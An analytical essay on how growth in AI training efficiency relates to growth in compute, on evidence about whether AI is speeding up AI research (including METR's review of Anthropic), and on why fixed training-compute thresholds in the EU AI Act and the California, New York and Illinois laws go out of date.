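Effective compute grows because developers use more physical compute and because better methods and data increase efficiency, meaning they get more out of each operation. AI progress comes to depend more on algorithms if efficiency accounts for a rising share of that growth. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year, and efficiency's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale is ln 3 / ln 15, or 41 per cent.

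Algorithms' share of progress can rise because efficiency grows faster or because compute grows more slowly. If efficiency growth rose to 5× a year, matching compute growth, the share would reach 50 per cent and effective compute would grow 25× a year. The share would also reach 50 per cent if compute growth fell to 3× a year, matching efficiency growth, but effective compute would then grow only 9× a year.

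### How long compute can keep growing fivefold

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites growth in training compute of 4× to 5× a year since 2010, and the fivefold growth reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is at the top of that range. Data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, so a recent slowdown could be hard to see.

The total computing power of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3× a year, more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Those runs can outpace the chip supply only by using a larger fraction of the chips or by running for longer, which cannot continue indefinitely. If the gap persisted for five years, the largest run would need about eight times its current share of the world's chip time. If training compute grew only as fast as the chip supply and efficiency still grew 3× a year, efficiency's share would be 48 per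 cent.

The chip supply has its own limits because AI chips need fast memory as well as processors, and data centres need electricity and land. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Money could also run short. If computation per dollar grows 1.5× a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, fivefold annual growth in compute requires spending to grow 3.3× a year. At that rate, if a training run costs $1 billion today, its successor in five years would cost about $400 billion. No industry can outgrow the rest of the economy at such rates for long, although revenue has kept up so far. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026.

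In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in both training compute and research staff to slow. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario.

### What a compute slowdown would do

Suppose the growth of training compute falls from 5× to 2× a year. If efficiency gains don't depend on compute, efficiency still grows 3× a year. Effective compute then grows 6× a year instead of 15×, and efficiency's share of that growth, measured in logarithms, rises to 61 per cent (ln 3 / ln 6).

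At the other extreme, efficiency gains depend entirely on scale. Efficiency grew 3× when compute grew 5×, so efficiency scales as compute to the power ln 3 / ln 5, or 0.68. If compute doubles each year, efficiency grows 2^0.68, or about 1.6×, a year. Effective compute then grows only 3.2× a year, and efficiency's share stays at 41 per cent.

Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.39, which suggests a case in between. If compute grows 5× a year, this advantage accounts for 1.9× of the 3× annual growth in efficiency and leaves 1.6× for everything else. If compute growth falls to 2× a year and the rest stays at 1.6×, the transformer's advantage contributes only 1.3×, and efficiency as a whole grows 2.1× a year.

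| Scenario | Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Efficiency's share | Effective compute after five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No slowdown | 5× | 3× | 15× | 41% | 760,000× |
| Slowdown, efficiency independent of scale | 2× | 3× | 6× | 61% | 7,800× |
| Slowdown, efficiency partly dependent on scale | 2× | 2.1× | 4.2× | 52% | 1,300× |
| Slowdown, efficiency wholly dependent on scale | 2× | 1.6× | 3.2× | 41% | 340× |

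The exponent of 0.39 comes from small models, so the middle case is only an illustration. In all three slowdowns, AI progresses much more slowly than it does now, even where algorithms come to supply most of the growth. For algorithms to supply most of the growth without a slowdown, efficiency has to improve faster than it does now. The main reason to expect that is that AI systems are starting to do AI research.

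### The returns to research

Economists who study this possibility use nearly the same equation as the budget model in the previous section:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

A is efficiency and R is research effort, with constants left out. λ is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. When the total research done so far doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r.

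Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). As efficiency rises, progress speeds up if r is above 1, because λ is then larger than β, and slows down if r is below 1.

For example, let λ be 1 and let the first doubling of efficiency take six months. With r = 2, the next three doublings take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 20 months, though in reality some limit would intervene first. With r = ½, the next three doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months. The accelerating case is often called a software intelligence explosion, because it needs no additional chips.

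When growth is steady, r equals the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates r for running language models and compares the result with earlier estimates from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Eth and Davidson (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
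| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Even the chess figure may be too high, because Erdil and colleagues' conversion of rating points into compute gives larger gains than hippke measured in direct matches. For SAT solvers, the competition records allow a rough calculation. If algorithms cut solving times by about 17 per cent a year, speed grew about 20 per cent a year, so r was above 1 only if research effort grew more slowly than speed.

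The estimates for language models depend heavily on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff, whose numbers grew about 2.4× a year. He divides the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of staff (0.86) to get 1.07, which is above the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also counts computing power and puts the growth of research inputs at 3× a year, a logarithmic rate of 1.10. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency rate by 1.10 gives 0.84, which is below the threshold.

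The value of r depends even more on the efficiency estimate. If research inputs grow 3× a year, Anson Ho's guess that efficiency grows 10× a year gives an r of 2.1, while Byrnes's estimate of 30 per cent a year for the core learning method gives 0.24. We can't tell from the data whether r is above or below 1.

Tadepalli also argues that r above 1 would not be enough, because making AI researchers cheaper helps only with the tasks they can do. The tasks that still need people would eventually limit the pace of research, so AI capabilities must also improve fast enough to reduce the work left to people. Tadepalli estimates, from METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of that remaining work.

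On these figures, capability progress is well above its threshold, at 3.45, but efficiency is only just above its own. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the inputs. The result depended mostly on efficiency. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli rightly warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, which is the main objection to the idea.

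*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined benchmark score) raised research effort by 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a model that the paper treats as about 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which works out at 9 per cent a point. Even this rate, which is probably too high, is below the threshold. But the effect per point has been growing, so an average over the past two years is a poor guide to next year.

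### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence that automation has begun to speed up efficiency gains comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

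METR measured the pace with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute. Doubling the pace therefore means squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute. In the example with 5× growth in compute and 3× in efficiency, effective compute would grow 225× a year instead of 15×. If compute still grew 5×, efficiency would have to grow 45×, and its share of the logarithmic growth in effective compute would rise from 41 to 70 per cent.

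That figure is sensitive to which benchmarks and models are included. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the benchmarks, which corresponds to a share between 46 and 80 per cent. Including models from other companies lowered the acceleration to 1.4×, for a share of 58 per cent. Outsiders also can't check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

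Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace:

1. Training compute supplies part of the progress and hasn't sped up, so efficiency has to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to be 4 to 9 times as productive.
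3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required gain is larger, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits, although such self-reports are often too high. With the growth rates used here, efficiency would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast in the first step, because it starts from a smaller share. The required gain in labour would then be even larger.

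Cotra's calculation doesn't include faster growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add such compute, because researchers with more ideas to test can make better use of it. In Tadepalli's model, the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling that rate takes 3.5 times as much labour if experimental compute is fixed, but only twice as much if experimental compute also doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

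If this is right, efficiency gains could account for a larger share of the growth in effective compute without making AI progress less dependent on chips, because developers would be using more of them for experiments.

### Whether experiments are a bottleneck

How much a shortage of experimental compute matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily developers can substitute compute and labour for each other. If wages rise 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a developer increases its compute per researcher by σ per cent.

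Suppose AI multiplies the supply of researchers by 100 while experimental compute stays the same, and the two inputs were equally important at the start. Research output then rises as follows:

| σ | Increase in research output |
| --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 35× |
| 1 | 10× |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0 | None |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, is below 1, fixed compute limits research output no matter how many researchers are added. At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double output. With σ below 1, an explosion on fixed compute would require ideas to become easier to find as the field advanced, which is unlikely.

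Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They got a σ of 2.58, so labour could replace compute fairly easily.

They then measured compute by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. The results differ because each operation became much cheaper, but the best models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to wages.

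Neither estimate is strong, since both rest on only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The choice of a third doesn't matter, but keeping the ratio fixed makes the number of large experiments constant by construction, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate, however, ignores that larger models need larger experiments. The models that Cotra and Tadepalli apply to Anthropic use a σ of 1, which is a reasonable compromise but is no better supported by evidence.

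Skilled researchers can get more out of the same chips by designing better experiments or working with smaller models. If a run with a thousandth of the compute predicts the result at full scale, a company can do a thousand times as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant advantage of this kind doesn't remove the compute bottleneck, but AI researchers who kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones could loosen it. However, Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

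Training compute could also be a bottleneck. Ho points out that existing estimates of r attribute efficiency gains to research effort when they may have come from larger training runs. Correcting for this would lower r, perhaps a great deal, but replacing the usual estimate of efficiency growth, 3× a year, with his own estimate of 10× would raise it. He thinks compute bottlenecks are probably strong, but not strong enough to rule out an explosion.

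But the dependence on scale may partly result from what developers chose to look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that they had little reason to develop methods for computers they didn't expect to own. While compute grew quickly, the most useful methods were those that worked well with the next generation of chips. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that work at a fixed scale. Ho suggests that these could come from better training data and better practice tasks for models. The argument is plausible, but a motive to find such improvements doesn't show that many exist.

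Progress could also be limited by bottlenecks other than chips, such as the parts of training that AI has not made more efficient. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls only from 100 units to 50.5, a gain of about 2×. AI systems are likely to improve first at work that a computer can easily check, such as speeding up code, so progress could come in spurts that end when the parts AI has not improved use most of the compute.

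A report by Phil Trammell, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, argues that even millions of AI researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing the work and combining the results. In the equation for r, this would mean a low λ.

METR's investigation is some evidence against strong bottlenecks so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or sharply diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding and has not yet had to work with a fixed supply of chips.

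### Current forecasts

In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, compute and efficiency are interchangeable sources of effective compute. As Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model requires an estimate of the effective compute needed to produce an automated coder, a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally based that estimate on METR's time horizons, but by August 2026 it preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Its forecasts changed little that month.

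Forecasts changed a great deal after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by 1.7×. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching that level by November 2026. Everyone in the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. They count AI researchers as superhuman when a company would rather have only them than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

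Their extrapolations don't require training compute to grow faster. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives a date in the second half of 2027, even without further acceleration from automation. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7× estimate, the median is February 2027.

These dates agree fairly well, but several rely on data from Anthropic, and the authors name METR's report as their largest single source of evidence. They also hadn't worked out why their earlier model was wrong. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be below about 1.5×, and the model runs that match that figure would give later dates.

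Other forecasts are less dramatic, though most of them predate METR's findings. In an August 2025 METR survey, forecasters with strong track records gave a median 8 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and AI experts gave 20 per cent. In February 2026, Ho gave about a 15 per cent chance that automated research would produce five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found in September 2026 that a self-sustaining acceleration was probably not under way, but did not rule one out in the near future. Jack Clark of Anthropic was more confident in May, giving a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

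### Observations that would settle the matter

A slowdown in training compute would most directly test whether efficiency gains depend on scale. If compute growth slowed to 2× a year, efficiency would rise 9-fold in two years if it were independent of scale, and 2.6-fold if it depended on scale entirely. Estimates of efficiency growth are so uncertain that two years might not be enough to tell these apart. After five years the figures would be 243-fold and 11-fold, and the difference would be easy to detect.

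Experiments could give an answer sooner. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of old and new methods would be far more informative if it were repeated with thousands of times as much compute. If the advantage of new methods kept growing at that scale, a slowdown in compute would also slow efficiency gains. Developers whose compute has stayed flat offer another test. If scale doesn't matter, their models should keep improving as fast as the leaders' models. This test would have to exclude models distilled from larger ones.

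An AI company could measure how much compute for experiments limits its research progress by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that varying the amount of AI labour would be cheaper than varying the number of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone helped nearly as much as doubling both, compute would not be much of a bottleneck.

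Research budgets provide similar evidence. When AI labour becomes cheaper, its share of spending should rise if it can easily replace experiments, and fall if every new idea needs another large test. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI labour is replacing experiments, but the models may mostly have replaced the work of human programmers, and the share may have started close to zero. A breakdown of spending on staff, AI labour and experiments over several years would be much better evidence, but no leading developer has published one.

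## How falling compute requirements affect legal thresholds

If training efficiency keeps improving at roughly the rates estimated so far, a law that classifies AI models by training compute will cover a different set of models each year, even if nobody amends it. Developers with growing budgets will train more and more models above the threshold, while other developers will reach the same capabilities with training runs below it.

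### The laws and bills in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of any law in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the provider of a model that poses systemic risk must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

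A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The Commission can reject the provider's argument. It can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as a systemic risk, so the threshold is not a strict boundary in either direction.

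California set its threshold ten times higher in SB 53, enacted in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers of these models must publish a basic report when they release one, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

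New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition of a frontier model and its revenue test. It is stricter than California's law in other ways. For example, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement.

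Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the framework and the yearly audits until 2028. The threshold and the revenue test again match California's.

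No federal statute sets a compute threshold for AI models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 operations, which no model on the market had reached at the time, but President Trump later revoked the order. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would also use 10^26 and let regulators adjust the number, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) lists it with the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act as three major proposals in Congress. None had become law by 4 December.

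| Law or bill | Line | Who has the heaviest duties | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Every provider above the line that doesn't rebut the presumption | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | From January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 |
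| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10^26 | The largest developers | Bill |

### What counts as training compute

Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, but the laws in all three states count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model with 7×10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 5×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning is therefore above their threshold, although neither stage would cross it alone.

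Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act explains how to read the threshold. The total includes all the compute the developer uses before release to improve the model's capabilities, such as compute for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text produced by another model).

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute toward a threshold. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance comes from pretraining, that fine-tuning typically adds only about 1 per cent to the total, and that developers would have to measure again after every adjustment. The second argument is weaker now, because some developers use far more compute than that to teach models to reason. But Heim and Koessler also cite evidence that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. When post-training achieves this with little compute,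 a threshold misses most of the gain whether or not it counts post-training.

Distillation exposes a bigger gap. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes a trillion tokens of training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the text takes about 2×10^24 FLOP. A developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on that text, which takes 6 × (3×10^10) × 10^12, or about 1.8×10^23 FLOP. The state laws count this training run but don't mention the compute used to generate the text. The EU's recital includes that compute, which brings the total to about 2.2×10^24, still well below the 10^25 threshold. Neither approach mentions the compute used to train the larger model, which could have been 5×10^26.

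New York's original law covered distilled models. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the 2026 amendments removed that provision, along with a requirement that a model's training compute cost at least $100 million. This made the states' laws more consistent but left none of them with a provision aimed directly at distillation.

None of these laws counts the compute a model uses to reason and answer questions after its release. Because of differences in that compute, two models with the same training compute can differ widely in what they can do.

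The state laws also differ slightly on companies that modify someone else's model. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model doesn't seem to qualify. Illinois refers more loosely to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", so it is less clear whether the start-up would qualify there.

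### How quickly a capability falls below the line

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with compute C₀, and the compute needed to reproduce it falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer needs

C(t) = C₀ / g^t.

Setting C(t) equal to the legal line T and solving for t gives the time until a developer can reach the capability without crossing the line:

t = ln(C₀ / T) / ln g.

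For a tenfold fall, this is ln 10 / ln g. The table also applies the formula to a capability that first appears at 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Tenfold fall | From 5×10^26 to 10^26 | From 5×10^26 to 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6× | 4.9 years | 3.4 years | 8.3 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
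| 10× | 1.0 year | 8 months | 1.7 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 5 months | 11 months |

The lowest rate comes from the NanoGPT speedrun. A common estimate for pretraining is 3× a year, Anson Ho's guess for all training is 10×, and Scher's weighted average for catch-up progress is 60×. At Scher's median of 16× a year, the compute requirement falls tenfold in ten months.

How long a legal threshold covers a capability depends on how quickly later developers can match that capability with less compute, so catch-up progress is the relevant rate. These developers can use published methods, better training text and the outputs of existing models. Estimates that exclude training on those outputs, known as distillation, will therefore overstate how long the threshold covers the capability.

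That makes the lower half of the table more relevant than the upper half, although the catch-up estimates are also the least certain. They are based on benchmark scores, and nobody has a comparable series for the capabilities these laws are mainly meant to address, such as expert-level help with biological weapons. The compute needed to reproduce those capabilities could fall faster or more slowly than it does for the average benchmark score.

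DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B show that models of similar ability can fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, Llama's 30.8 million chip-hours of training come to about 4×10^25 FLOP and DeepSeek's 2.8 million to about 4×10^24. DeepSeek-V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1 and did about as well or better on many tests. This comparison doesn't give a reliable yearly rate for the fall in compute requirements, because it covers only two models and Llama was not especially efficient.

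### More models above the line

Growth in training compute causes a different problem, because lawmakers chose these lines to cover a small number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each line by the end of 2028. They did it in three steps:

1. They projected the total compute used for AI, which grows about 4.1× a year in their median case.
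2. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

| Line | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

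In April 2025 the lower threshold covered about 15 times as many models as the higher one. In the median forecast for 2028 it covers only twice as many, because a large share of new models exceed both. The number of new models above each threshold also rises every year, so a regulator that hires staff for today's caseload will soon be understaffed.

Epoch AI expects the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to reach about 30 by 2027 and to pass 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. A constant annual growth rate between those figures gives about 56 in 2028, which is below Kumar and Manning's median but inside their range.

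Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models a year will use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Their median stays at 14 to 16 through 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35. The count is stable because it depends on how developers divide compute among models and hardly at all on the total. In 2023 about 90 per cent of training compute went to models in this group. If the largest model used 20 per cent of all training compute, and models in the group used a third as much on average, the group would have 13 or 14 models (0.9 ÷ (0.2 × ⅓)). Multiplying everyone's compute by 100 wouldn't change that number.

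These forecasts don't show how many models any law will cover. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will never be available in the EU, and that the Act may not apply to image and video generators. But it could apply to companies that modify existing models, which the forecast leaves out. Their database includes only notable models, so it probably undercounts smaller ones.

Covering too many models also burdens developers less under the state laws than you'd expect from the number of models covered. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't need a framework or an audit. The EU has no such revenue test, so a small provider above 10^25 has the full set of duties unless it rebuts the presumption. The Commission would have to consider more of these rebuttals each year, as the leading models move further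 above the fixed threshold.

### Dangerous capabilities below the line

California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Until the law changes, developers whose models all stay below 10^26 operations have no duties under it. The law encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require it, so the state may not learn of the first serious incident with a model below the threshold.

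The revenue test leaves a second gap. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could train a model far above 10^26 operations without needing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies these policies should cover as one of the choices California still faces in implementing the law.

The EU's approach is more flexible because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. But the Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, and that comparison changes every year. Suppose a leading model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Two years later, another provider trains a model with the same ability using slightly more than 10^25 FLOP. The new model is well behind the leaders, so its provider has grounds to rebut the presumption, even though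 the model is as dangerous as the first one was. The Commission might well refuse the rebuttal, but a definition based on the frontier makes refusal harder to justify than it should be.

How a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models covers too many as training compute grows, while one meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability covers too few as algorithms become more efficient. Both problems grow at the same time, and raising or lowering the threshold eases one but worsens the other.

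### Who reaches new dangers first

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given capability and lets those with the most compute reach higher capabilities than before. If new dangers appear at those higher levels, the developers with the most compute will probably encounter them first.

For example, suppose a leader trains with 5×10^26 FLOP and a follower with 5×10^24, and both become three times as efficient each year. The follower matches the leader's current model after 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). By then, the leader can do with 5×10^26 FLOP what would take 5×10^28 with today's methods, so the follower is still a factor of 100 behind in effective compute.

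A compute threshold can therefore give early warning of a danger even if it can't contain it. The leader's model is above the threshold, so regulators should learn about a new capability while few developers can reproduce it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly argues that responsible development at the frontier could give society time to understand a capability and prepare defences before it spreads. The formula for t estimates how much time there is.

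That warning period gets longer as the leaders use more compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that first appears at 5×10^26 drops below the 10^26 threshold in 1.5 years. If the leaders' training compute grows fivefold in a year, a capability that first appears a year later, at 2.5×10^27, takes 2.9 years. The newest capabilities therefore start further above the threshold, even as older ones drop below it.

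The argument is weaker if followers become more efficient faster than leaders do, as distillation allows. If the follower improves 10× a year and the leader 3×, a hundredfold gap shrinks to about ninefold in two years. The follower still can't get far ahead by copying, because it needs a better model to learn from, but the warning period is much shorter. Gains that grow with scale have the opposite effect, since they help the leader more.

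Early warning also depends on somebody looking for the danger and reporting it. A leading developer could overlook a capability, or use a model only internally for months. The state laws partly address internal use by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from it, by default every three months.

### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but they defend it because regulators need a measure that is easy to calculate, available before training starts and possible for outsiders to verify. Capability tests track risk better, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts developers with small budgets.

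They therefore recommend using a threshold only as an initial filter. Crossing it should lead to notification, evaluations and a risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. Regulators could still require some precautions from the start, as long as they can drop them later if the model turns out to be harmless. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly describes a threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

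Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misjudges the purpose of thresholds and describes the existing rules inaccurately. They argue that better algorithms weaken a threshold gradually, which is different from a developer finding a way around it.

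Treating the threshold as a filter answers half of Hooker's objection. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, an evaluation can clear it at modest cost, but a dangerous model that stays below the threshold is not evaluated, so the mistake goes uncorrected. How much this matters depends on the rate of catch-up progress. At 3× a year, "gradually" is a fair description, and a legislature that reviews its law every year or two can keep up. At 16× or 60× a year, the compute needed to match a leading model's capability could fall below the threshold between two legislative sessions.

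Hooker's objection also applies more strongly to the American state laws than to the EU's Act. In all three states, compute alone determines whether a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model. The classification doesn't change if a developer shows that a model above the threshold is harmless, or if the state shows that one below it is dangerous. However, the state laws mostly require disclosure, so misclassifying a model is less serious than it would be if crossing the threshold triggered a ban or a licensing requirement.

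### The dispute over a federal line at 10^25

In October 2026, Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill began to circulate in Congress. On 17 October, David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but expected the bill to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

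Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the proposed threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. Sacks argued that the rules would favour established developers such as Anthropic, because large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

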